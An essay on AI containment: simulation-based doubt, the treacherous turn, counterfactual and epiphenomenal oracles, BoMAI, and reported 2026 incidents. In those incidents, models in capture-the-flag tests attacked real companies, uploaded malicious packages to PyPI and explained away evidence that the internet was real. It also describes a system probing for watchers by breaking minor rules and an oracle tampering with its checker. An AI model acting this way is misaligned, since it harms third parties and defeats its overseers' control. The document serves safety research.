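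Simulating a convincing world also takes a lot of computing, especially if it has people in it. If operators want an agent that answers a company's email to doubt whether its customers are real, they need simulated customers who remember last week's complaint, suppliers who quote sensible prices and news that is consistent. Cannell expects the scenery to take little computing, because a simulator can skip whatever nobody observes, but he expects the amount to grow with the number of observers. If the agent deals with 200 people, and simulating each takes a tenth as much computing as running the agent, simulating them all takes 20 times as much computing as the agent does, and the agent's replies to them don't help any real customers.

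Narrow technical tasks need far less realism. A system that proves theorems sees only a statement and a program that checks its proofs, so an exercise looks just like a problem that someone needs solved. Operators could mix one real problem with 99 exercises and tell the system so. The system might still learn a lot about the outside world, as in the peptide example, but it wouldn't know which problem was real. But ordinary barriers also work well for such tasks, because the operators can accept only a proof and check it with a simple program. So doubt adds less security here than it would for an agent that deals with people, if anyone could keep such an agent in doubt.

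### What would the simulators want?

Even a system that thinks it is probably in a simulation has no obvious reason to think the simulators like humans. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement suggests that a superintelligence might just as well worry about upsetting an alien by *not* killing people. If *r* and *k* are equal, the left side of the formula is zero, so the doubt has no effect.

Matolcsi (2024) answers this objection in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He traces the basic idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. If people one day build a safe superintelligence and spread through space, they could run many simulations of worlds like ours on the verge of advanced AI. They would give ten real planets to an AI that took over one of these worlds but left its people alive and free. An AI that harmed them could expect at most a computer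 to run on. An AI that took over the real Earth couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. Matolcsi wrote his own post partly so that such an AI would read it and conclude that people like him might be running its world.

His plan also helps with the third premise, even for a system that wants unlimited resources, because it asks the AI to give up only one planet. With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 0 as before, sparing the Earth is worthwhile if

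$$q \times 0.2 \times 10 > (1-q) \times 1$$

which holds whenever *q* is above one third.

Soares objected that humanity's chance of building a safe superintelligence might be minuscule. If success required 75 even-odds quantum events to all turn out in our favour, the chance would be about 1 in 38 sextillion, and the few civilisations that succeeded wouldn't have enough resources to save all the others. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider every civilisation broadly like ours, including more competent ones, and that the successful ones could run more simulations to make up for low odds.

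The AI may give up more than one planet by sparing the Earth, though. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay in expanding into space puts about three galaxies out of reach for ever. If sparing the Earth slowed the AI down, people would have to promise it far more than ten planets. Some AIs might also want things that no decent simulator would provide, and others might not take simulation arguments seriously. Matolcsi compares these last AIs to people who are shrewd in politics but would never give up a real planet for a hypothetical one. Bostrom takes the simulation hypothesis more seriously, and in *AI creation and the cosmic host* he lists it among the main reasons to believe that powerful beings exist beyond our civilisation.

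Matolcsi's plan doesn't keep a system in its box, even if it works. It applies to an AI that has already taken over the world, and Matolcsi warns that the AI might kill a great many people while taking over if that improved its chances. At best, the plan limits the harm *D* from a successful escape.

### Simulation Theology

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes a more direct approach, which is to teach a system that its simulators care about people. His Simulation Theology is a set of doctrines for AI systems. They describe our universe as a simulation that an all-knowing optimiser runs to train humanity for work in the reality above. Under these doctrines, if an AI killed or enslaved people, the simulation would lose its purpose, and the optimiser might intervene or shut the simulation down, along with the AI. The AI can never leave the simulation, so it can't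 hope to replace humans as the ones in training.

Habdank presents this as a hypothesis to test. The paper reports no experiments on AI systems and relies on an analogy with people. He argues that belief in a god who sees everything restrains even people with psychopathic traits, and that a similar belief could restrain an AI when nobody is supervising it. In one study he cites, Shariff and Norenzayan (2007) found that reminding people of God before an anonymous economic game made them more generous. This finding is weak support for a claim about psychopathy, and it doesn't show whether a language model would believe such a doctrine or act on it.

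He does propose a way to test the idea. Developers would first fine-tune existing models on scenarios based on the doctrine and measure how often the models deceived people. They would then look for the doctrine's concepts in the models' internal activity, add the doctrine to the written principles that guide training, and finally include it in training from the start. The test would succeed if the models deceived people less than models trained by standard methods, and behaved the same whether or not anyone was supervising. The first stage would be fairly easy, and a clear result would be more informative than the analogy.

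Habdank acknowledges that a model might only pretend to believe, and that a superintelligence might prefer a simpler explanation of its world. It might also read his paper, which explains that he designed each doctrine for its effect on AI behaviour. The method is therefore weak by Kerckhoffs's standard, under which security should not depend on keeping a system's design secret.

Sincere belief could also cause trouble. The optimiser supposedly wants people to develop resilience under adversity, among other traits, so an AI that believed this might decide that curing diseases would interfere with humanity's training. Habdank expects his AI to help with problems such as climate change, but he also wants uncertainty about the optimiser's goals to discourage it from trying to create utopias, and it isn't clear which improvements the AI would consider too utopian.

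Habdank wants AI systems to believe in a cosmic judge, while Cannell wants to keep that belief out of the simbox because it hides an agent's motives. If developers taught a model Simulation Theology and it then behaved well, they would face the problem Cannell describes, and they wouldn't know what the model would do if it stopped believing.

### Good behaviour that stops

A system that doubts whether it has reached the real world may wait before acting against people. Bostrom calls the general danger the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. In nested worlds, a system might look just like a trustworthy one in nine simulated worlds, then misbehave in the tenth because it has concluded that this one is real. It might not even need to survive the trial, since Bostrom suggests that an AI could malfunction in an especially reassuring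 way so that engineers would place more trust in a successor with similar goals.

It could also test whether anyone is watching by breaking a minor rule. Suppose the system is 90% sure that it is in a simulation with someone watching, and thinks that a watcher would react to a small breach 80% of the time. It makes one forbidden network request, and nothing happens. Its credence falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1} \approx 0.64$$

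which is already below the 83% that kept the system with modest goals in its box. After a second breach without a reaction, it falls to about 0.26. A successful escape that goes unpunished is stronger evidence still, and it arrives when the operators most need the system to remain in doubt.

However, the simulators might be waiting until the end to judge the system. If the system believes that, it can't infer anything from their silence, and it could stay cautious indefinitely. This reply works better for distant simulators than for developers who run nested worlds, because the developers have to reward or punish the system at some point to convince it that its conduct matters.

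Matolcsi tries to avoid the problem by setting a deadline. To earn its planets, the AI must change its own code so that it can never harm people, and must do so before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. Trying to find out first counts as breaking the rules. If the AI complies, it doesn't matter what it learns later. But it would need to know how to bind itself and its successors permanently, which Matolcsi admits amounts to solving the alignment problem for itself.

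### What deception does to trust

Nested worlds work by making the system doubt what its developers show it. As Soares points out, the system must therefore know that its developers are willing to deceive it, which gives it a reason to protect its thinking from them.

The system also has a reason to discount what its developers say when they are telling the truth. Suppose 95% of an agent's sessions are tests, and the developers always say "these customers are real" when it is true. The table shows what the agent should believe after hearing this, depending on how often the developers also say it in tests.

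| Tests in which the developers say it falsely | Agent's credence that this is a test |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One in ten | 66% |
| Half | 90.5% |
| All | 95% |

The database agent described earlier deleted records once it was more than 90% sure that the customers were invented. If its developers lie in one test in ten, a true warning that the customers are real still stops it, but if they lie in half, it deletes the records despite the warning. Developers who lie this often can no longer prevent such a mistake by simply telling the system the truth.

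Promises of reward lose their value in the same way. Bostrom notes that even without lies, an AI might reasonably worry that its operator will change his mind, raise the standard or fail to notice that it has done its part. It might then decide that seizing the reward is safer than waiting for it. Nested worlds make this worse, because the system has to trust a promise from people it knows have deceived it about where it is.

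Not every test damages trust. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and the staff still believe what payroll tells them, partly because they know about the tests and the company doesn't fake their payslips. Developers could similarly keep secret which sessions are tests, as with Armstrong's random checks, but never falsely claim that a session is real. They could then save an explicit statement, that people are at risk, for the real sessions where a mistake would be most harmful.

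That warning would protect people if the system cares about them. But a system that wants to escape would learn from it that the outside is real, so the developers should give the warning only where the barrier is strong enough to hold even when the system has no doubt about what is real.

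## Can a system be designed to have no reason to leave?

The methods in the last section are meant to keep a system unsure whether anything outside its box is real. Designers could instead let the system know exactly where it is, and give it goals that nothing outside the box would help it reach. In the decision model, this would reduce *G*, the gain from escaping, to zero.

Three designs aim to give the system no reason to leave, and each depends more than the last on what the system believes. The counterfactual oracle works even if the system fully understands its situation. The epiphenomenal oracle has to be certain of something false. Boxed Myopic AI has to learn a detailed account of how the room it is in determines its reward.

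### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle alongside their low-bandwidth design. It can write answers of any length, because its safety comes from the reward instead of a limit on bits. It works like this:

1. Operators ask about something they can measure later, such as whether a company will make a profit this year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random device occasionally hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
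3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic checker waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

If *R* is the score for accuracy, and *I*ᴇ is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 when it doesn't, the oracle's reward is

$$R' = I_E \cdot R$$

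The score has to be one that the oracle maximises by giving its honest estimate. One such score is 1 − (*F* − *o*)², where *o* is the probability the oracle states and *F* is 1 if the company makes a profit and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the oracle thinks a profit is 70% likely, and erasures happen 1% of the time.

| Answer | Score if hidden | Reward if people read it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
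| "70%" | 0.79 | 0 | 0.0079 |
| "100%" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.0070 |
| A message that would persuade readers to release it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An oracle that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer earns more from an honest forecast than from a message persuading people to release it. An ordinary oracle is also rewarded when people read the answer, so it would choose the persuasive message if release let it give itself a perfect score.

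Nobody has to deceive the counterfactual oracle, because release would come too late to earn it any reward. It can know that people will read its answer 99 times out of 100 and that the right message would set it free.

The incentive applies only to the parts of the answer that the checker scores. If the oracle could add a paragraph of explanation that had no effect on its score, it would be indifferent to how the paragraph affected readers. Operators can safely ask for many forecasts at once, because the checker can add up their scores, but they should be wary of unscored text.

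### Acting on a belief the system doesn't hold

The same trick works in other settings. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call the result "effective disbelief", meaning that an agent behaves as if an event could never happen, without believing it is impossible.

They illustrate it with a coin. Someone who falsely believes that a fair coin is certain to land tails will bet against heads at any odds. Someone who knows the coin is fair will accept the same bets if their payment is fixed whenever it lands heads, because the bets then affect their payment only if it lands tails.

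Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general version. Take an agent that maximises *R* and acts as if some event *Z* were impossible. It behaves just like an agent with accurate beliefs that maximises

$$R' = I_Z\,c + (1 - I_Z)\,R$$

where *I*_Z is 1 if *Z* happens and *c* is any constant. If *Z* is "somebody reads the answer" and *c* is zero, this is the counterfactual oracle.

The main example is a robot at a concert. It gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot's first impression is right two times in three. Staff check 1% of visitors, correct any mistake and take a point off the robot for it. Judging each visitor honestly earns the robot about 0.50 points per visitor, but giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so it does that. If its reward counts only for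 visitors whom the staff check, it gives wristbands only to those it thinks are adults, even though it still knows that checks are rare.

The theorem requires that the agent cannot influence whether *Z* happens. An oracle that could tamper with the random device would have a strong reason to do so, because guaranteed erasure would raise its expected reward from 0.0079 to 0.79. The device therefore needs its own strong barrier.

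A related method aims to remove an agent's incentive to resist having its goal changed. When operators switch it to a new goal, they give it extra reward equal to the difference between what it expected under the old goal and what it expects under the new one. If those are 10 and 4, it receives 6 and has nothing to gain by preventing the switch. However, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting this part of its reward, so it has no reason to preserve it.

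A weakness of indifference in general is that a system with nothing to gain by leaving its box also has nothing to lose, unless its designers give it a reason to stay. It won't search for a hole in the box for the sake of freedom, but it has no reason to report one either.

### Who checks the hidden answers?

The counterfactual oracle can still gain by attacking the checker, because the checker provides all its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the checker can't be manipulated. A critic can fairly object that the design moves the hard problem from the human reader to a machine, and that the operators have promised not to look at the answers that might contain an attack.

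Using a program instead of a person to score answers still helps, because a program that subtracts one number from another is far easier to secure than a person reading an essay, and it can reject anything that isn't a number. But the program also needs the true outcome. If it reads profits from a company database, an oracle with a hidden network connection could change the database to match its forecast. The reward therefore still gives the oracle a reason to leave its box in the 1% of cases where people don't read the answer, though not in the other 99%.

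The checker also limits what operators can ask. To find out whether a medical treatment works, they have to be willing to test it after an erasure, even though nobody will ever see the forecast. The oracle learns slowly because it learns only from erasures. If 1% of answers are erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 lessons.

After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might expect them to, and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Separate organisations could cause the same problem without noticing if they hide their own oracles' answers at different times, because each oracle would then learn from a world in which the others' forecasts had been published.

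Like the low-bandwidth oracle, this design fails if the system cares about rewards for later questions. Such a system could use one of its answers to influence the people who read it and gain control of its later rewards. Shutting it down after each answer doesn't by itself prevent this, because its goals may extend past the shutdown.

Even an oracle that cares only about the current question might be tempted to help a copy get released if it expects similar oracles to choose as it does. An erased episode can last for months while the checker waits for the outcome, and during that time people read answers from other copies. If one of those answers got a copy released, that copy could take over the checker and give the waiting oracle a perfect score. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes would ignore this possibility, but designers would have to make sure that it reasons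 that way.

### When the answer changes the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the profit the network had predicted.

The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would earn 6 if the forecast were hidden, it learned to predict 6. When people read that forecast, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would have come true after publication was 10.5.

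*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to counterfactual questions for this reason. Anyone who asks the question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody reads it describes the wrong world. The paper prefers to ask what will happen once people know the forecast. A forecast *p* for an event *B*, given background facts *A*, then has to satisfy

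$$P(B \mid A,\ \text{answer} = p) = p$$

More than one forecast may prove accurate once people have read it. If an oracle gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, customers may stay calm and make that figure correct. If it says 95%, they may rush to withdraw their money and make that figure correct instead. An oracle that chooses between the two forecasts decides what happens to the bank. A counterfactual oracle avoids that choice, but its forecasts are somewhat less accurate as a result.

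Operators can at least estimate how large the inaccuracy is. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that a counterfactual oracle can work without a reward, as a plain predictor that continues a series of observations as if it had just received a message announcing an erasure. Operators can run it with and without that message and compare the results. A large difference, such as 6 versus 10.5, indicates that the forecast would influence events.

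### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A more ambitious idea than removing the reward is to train a system to be very unlikely to develop goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach and contrasts it with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already had goals.

Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and no part of its training depends on what its predictions cause. This rules out the common practice of rewarding a model when people like its answers, as well as choosing between versions of the predictor by how well they work in use. The data separate facts from claims, so "the company is sound" would appear as "the chairman said that the company is sound". This is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the aims of the people whose words it learns from.

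The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. When several forecasts would each come true if released, as with the bank, separate software chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. Another check withholds an answer if the predictor forecasts too high a chance of serious harm from releasing it.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

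$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*_shell is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply that share by. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

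Those numbers are invented, and the result depends on whether the real ones are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because causing a catastrophe would take many coordinated wrong answers, and nothing in training rewards that coordination. This argument is plausible for elaborate plots but doesn't cover a single unintended mistake. The paper leaves such mistakes out of its scope, along with misuse and the safety of agents that other people build on the predictor.

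### An oracle that thinks it has no effects

The counterfactual oracle's reward gives it no reason to influence what readers do, but doesn't restrict how it works out its answer. The oracle might still take over other computers to make its forecast more accurate, in case the checker scores it. In the LessWrong post *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) tries to prevent this by changing what the oracle believes.

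An epiphenomenon is something that has causes but no effects. The epiphenomenal oracle is certain that nothing it does can affect the world it observes or its own internal state. It writes correct answers because it values writing them, without expecting anyone to receive them. If its box has a hole, the oracle may understand exactly how a computer like itself could get out, but it believes that any attempt it made would be futile.

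The idea uses a known defect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Such an agent can't understand that dropping an anvil on its own computer would destroy it. This is a serious flaw in a robot, but SilentCal argues that an oracle has few chances to destroy its own computer.

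Whether the system stays certain depends on how it learns. Under Bayes' rule, a belief with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose another oracle starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion that its actions have effects. Three observations that are each 100 times more likely if its actions do have effects would raise the suspicion to 50%, and a fourth would raise it to 99%. After the same four observations, the epiphenomenal oracle would still put the probability at zero and would explain them some other way.

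A system that learns by trial and error doesn't need the belief. It repeats a pattern of activity that has been followed by faster answers, whatever its model of the world implies about causes. SilentCal accepts that the design can't work for such systems, and worries that a suitable oracle might build one as a helper. This restriction is severe because developers train many current models partly by trial and error.

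Even if the certainty lasts, the oracle can do harm by accident. In SilentCal's example, it needs a calculation too long for its own hardware. It happens to create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which does the calculation and sends back the result. Because the oracle can't conclude that it caused this, it decides that the world must contain another AI much like itself.

The oracle has now broken into computers around the world and has no reason to stop. Good values wouldn't stop it, for the same reason they didn't stop the database agent. An oracle that is certain it affects nothing would put the chance of harming anyone at zero.

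The belief also does little to make answers safe. The oracle may predict what would happen if the imagined AI published the same forecast, which brings back the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. SilentCal therefore expects to need a separate safeguard for answers, such as the counterfactual reward.

Designers might get some of the benefit without the false belief. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes agents that learn an accurate model of the world but plan with an edited copy of it. The edits can always make an agent indifferent to a chosen part of the world. Deleting everything the agent values would make it perfectly indifferent but also useless. The hard part is removing the dangerous incentives while leaving enough for the agent to do its job.

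### Boxed Myopic AI

The third design is an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.

BoMAI's work is divided into episodes. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets zero reward for every remaining step. The next episode starts only after an operator returns and the door locks again. BoMAI is "myopic", meaning that it chooses each action only to increase its reward in the current episode.

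Together, these rules remove the usual reason for seeking power. The agent can influence the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then the agent has received all the reward it is designed to maximize, so taking over the world wouldn't increase that reward.

BoMAI also has a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes. It asks for the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while needing the mentor less and less. In the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explains that the agent shouldn't explore by itself because a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone, in case that earned it more reward.

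### What if the reward is whatever the memory holds?

Cohen and colleagues point out two gaps in their argument for BoMAI's safety. The first is that the agent has to learn how its world works. Even if nothing outside the box can affect its reward, that fact changes the agent's behaviour only once the agent believes it.

The second gap is subtler. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and somebody could change them later. The agent might therefore consider two accounts of what its reward is:

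- The reward is the number that the operator enters during the episode.
- The reward is the number that the computer's memory eventually holds.

As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both accounts fit everything the agent has seen. But under the second, the agent would benefit from tricking the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that changed the stored numbers. More experience wouldn't show which account is right unless somebody did tamper with the memory, so the agent could perfectly predict what it ordinarily observes and still have a reason to act on the outside world.

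Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour the first account from the start. BoMAI uses a huge number of world-models, each a program that predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. Each program has a small memory it can use during an episode and an unlimited one it can use only between episodes. The less memory a program needs during an episode, the higher the initial probability BoMAI assigns it. In the 2019 version, a program with ℓ cells of small memory gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

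Before reporting the stored reward, a program based on the second account has to compute how events outside the room will change that reward, which uses small memory. A program based on the first account can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, then compute the outside changes using the unlimited memory. If tracking the outside world takes 10 extra cells, the program based on the second account starts with about a thousandth of the other program's weight when β is 0.5, and a ten-billionth when β is 0.1.

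### The theorem and its assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if, in that model, the reward for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign}) = 1$$

So by making the memory penalty severe enough, designers can bring the probability of eventual safety as close to 1 as they like. The proof has four steps:

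1. BoMAI's chosen world-model eventually becomes very accurate about the results of the agent's own behaviour.
2. Any model that is this accurate but not benign needs more small memory than a perfectly accurate model does.
3. If the penalty is severe enough, BoMAI very probably stops choosing models that need more small memory than a perfectly accurate one.
4. The models it goes on choosing must therefore be benign.

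Step 2 is the Space Requirements Assumption. It seems reasonable, since tracking a room and the world around it should take more memory than tracking the room alone. But nobody has proved it, and the theorem fails without it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of AI agents that play simple control games. For each of ten games, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. These networks tended to be larger for games described by more numbers. The network for a pendulum game described by 3 numbers had a layer 8 units wide, while the one for the hardest walking game, described by 24 numbers, had a layer 1,600 units wide.

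This is weak support, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. An easier walking game, also described by 24 numbers, needed only 400 units, so difficulty matters as well as size. The networks also had to play the games rather than predict them. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues hadn't found such data.

### What the theorem leaves open

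No computer could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers will build the same features into practical systems. The theorem wouldn't automatically apply to those systems, because they would search for good world-models by some shortcut, which might favour different models.

The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. This assumption is normal in computer science but questionable here, because a badly motivated agent might arrange such tampering.

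More seriously, the theorem shows only that BoMAI will probably become safe at some point, not when, so it guarantees nothing about early episodes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the dangerous period may never occur. The agent should learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, since the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. Learning enough about the outside world to make plans there should take much longer.

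In the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an earlier version of the design didn't need any special treatment of memory to get a long-run guarantee. Whenever the agent acted on a false theory about its memory, the theory would fail and lose credibility, so the agent could make such mistakes only a limited number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't depend on the agent trying something dangerous first. That is a good reason for the memory penalty. It also shows that a guarantee about the distant future may provide little safety by itself, since one successful takeover would fall within the limited number of mistakes it allows.

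Even a benign world-model doesn't ensure that the agent's answers are good. BoMAI tries to please the operator before the door opens, so it has an incentive to be convincing, whether or not it is right. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because the episode ends if the operator rushes to hospital.

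Cohen's remedy is to alternate between consulting the system and testing its answers outside. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it, and return better prepared to judge the next one. In another variant, two agents in the room argue opposite sides and the operator picks a winner. Both methods depend on people improving at spotting bad arguments faster than the agents improve at making them.

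Dai also worried that an agent seeking high rewards could talk the operator into a whole new view of the world, which the operator might then spread after leaving the room. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely, because the agent would have no interest in what happened afterwards and so wouldn't steer towards it. That is reassuring about deliberate plots, but an idea that wins over one person may also win over others. BoMAI's text channel gives it far more room for such persuasion than the low-bandwidth oracle has.

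The agent could also try blackmail, threatening to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. It wouldn't care if the damage happened. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would rarely be credible, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. That works as long as the operator can tell which of their later actions would carry out the threat.

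### Why the door has to be real

One commenter asked whether the box had to work, or whether it was enough for the agent to believe that it did. If the agent keeps learning, the box probably does have to work.

Suppose the room had a hidden network connection, and a message sent through it could change the operator's screen during the episode. An accurate world-model would then include the possible effect of outside events on the current reward. The more BoMAI learned about its situation, the more reason it would have to use the connection. The Space Requirements Assumption would fail too, because a perfectly accurate model would no longer be benign.

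If the room is sound, the agent's learning helps the operators, because each episode that ends when the door opens is further evidence that nothing outside can help the agent in time. Operators also don't need to hide the design, since even full plans of the room would give the agent no reason to leave. This part of BoMAI therefore meets Kerckhoffs's standard much better than nested worlds or Simulation Theology do.

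The epiphenomenal oracle's belief is false from its first answer, so its designers have to prevent evidence from changing that belief. BoMAI can be left free to revise its belief in light of evidence, because the door makes the belief true. However, a leak in the room would both breach the barrier and make the belief false.

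## What have AI systems done when they believed they were boxed?

In 2026, operators described a closed exercise to several AI systems whose boxes in fact had a way out, the kind of flaw that would undo BoMAI. Some of the systems attacked real companies and people. Their written reasoning and researchers' later replays are the best evidence so far of how a system acts when it thinks nothing outside the box is real.

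Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice network to retrieve secret data, called the flag. Players are supposed to attack something in these exercises, so the models' fault was attacking the wrong targets. The main cases differ in what the operators told the model and in what was true.

| Case | What the model was told | What was true |
|---|---|---|
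| Four incidents at Anthropic | It had no internet access | A mistake had left the internet open |
| The UK AI Security Institute's incident | Nothing against using the internet | The institute had opened it on purpose |
| The institute's replays of that incident | The person under attack was real | The whole replay was simulated |

### A closed exercise with an open connection

The four incidents at Anthropic happened in exercises that one outside partner built. Anthropic counts seven runs in all, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

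The four models were wrong about different things. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it instead, downloading users' email addresses and deleting an account. It knew the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers when researchers later paused the transcript at various points and asked. But in 75% of its answers it also said it had permission, usually reasoning that the exercise network could reach the company's site. When asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

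An unreleased research model lost its target, a practice machine, when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model used about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) to work out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then assumed that some neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into them. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

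The third model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried it seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it got into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning steps it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

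The case that worries Anthropic most involves Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, all probably belonging to security firms that examine new packages in isolation. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

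Only Mythos 5 and the research model acted on anything like the belief that the outside was fake. The other two misunderstood the limits of the exercise, and the replays showed that different evidence affects this mistake.

### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 had plenty of signs that the internet was real. Anthropic tested whether the model could recognize them by showing each result from the incident, without any context, to a fresh copy of it. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the rest.

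On one of those three occasions, it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided on the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions and was near zero by the time the model published the package. It rose back to about 40% after the software replaced the model's long working history with a summary. The evidence of real effects hadn't weakened while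 the figure was falling, so the model's own accumulated reasoning probably caused much of the decline.

In July, Anthropic gave a more charitable explanation of the incidents, saying that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had withdrawn this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

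Its later verdict was that the models showed biased reasoning, meaning that they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though its plan led it to do things that hardly belong in a hacking exercise, such as hunting for cryptocurrency. Opus 4.7 was more plainly reckless, because it attacked a company it knew was real without checking whether it was allowed to.

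Anthropic found no attempt to conceal any of this and no goal beyond solving the exercise, which rules out a planned deception of the operators fairly well. But the models' answers weren't fully candid. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read.

### What would have stopped them?

To find out what the models' behavior depended on, Anthropic edited the transcripts at key moments and let the models continue from there. Another model simulated the results of their actions, so nothing real was at risk.

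| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A line saying that the machine was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the limits, just before its next step | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% |
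| Research model | An opening to its own reasoning saying that this was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Research model | An opening saying that this was a simulation | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Attacked or browsed in 67%, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading public pages and similar |
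| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

For the research model, belief seems to have mattered a great deal. The test that gave it an opening sentence to take as its own thought comes closest here to changing only the belief, although the sentence may also have worked as an instruction. Without such a sentence, the model rarely acted on what it knew. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions are correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

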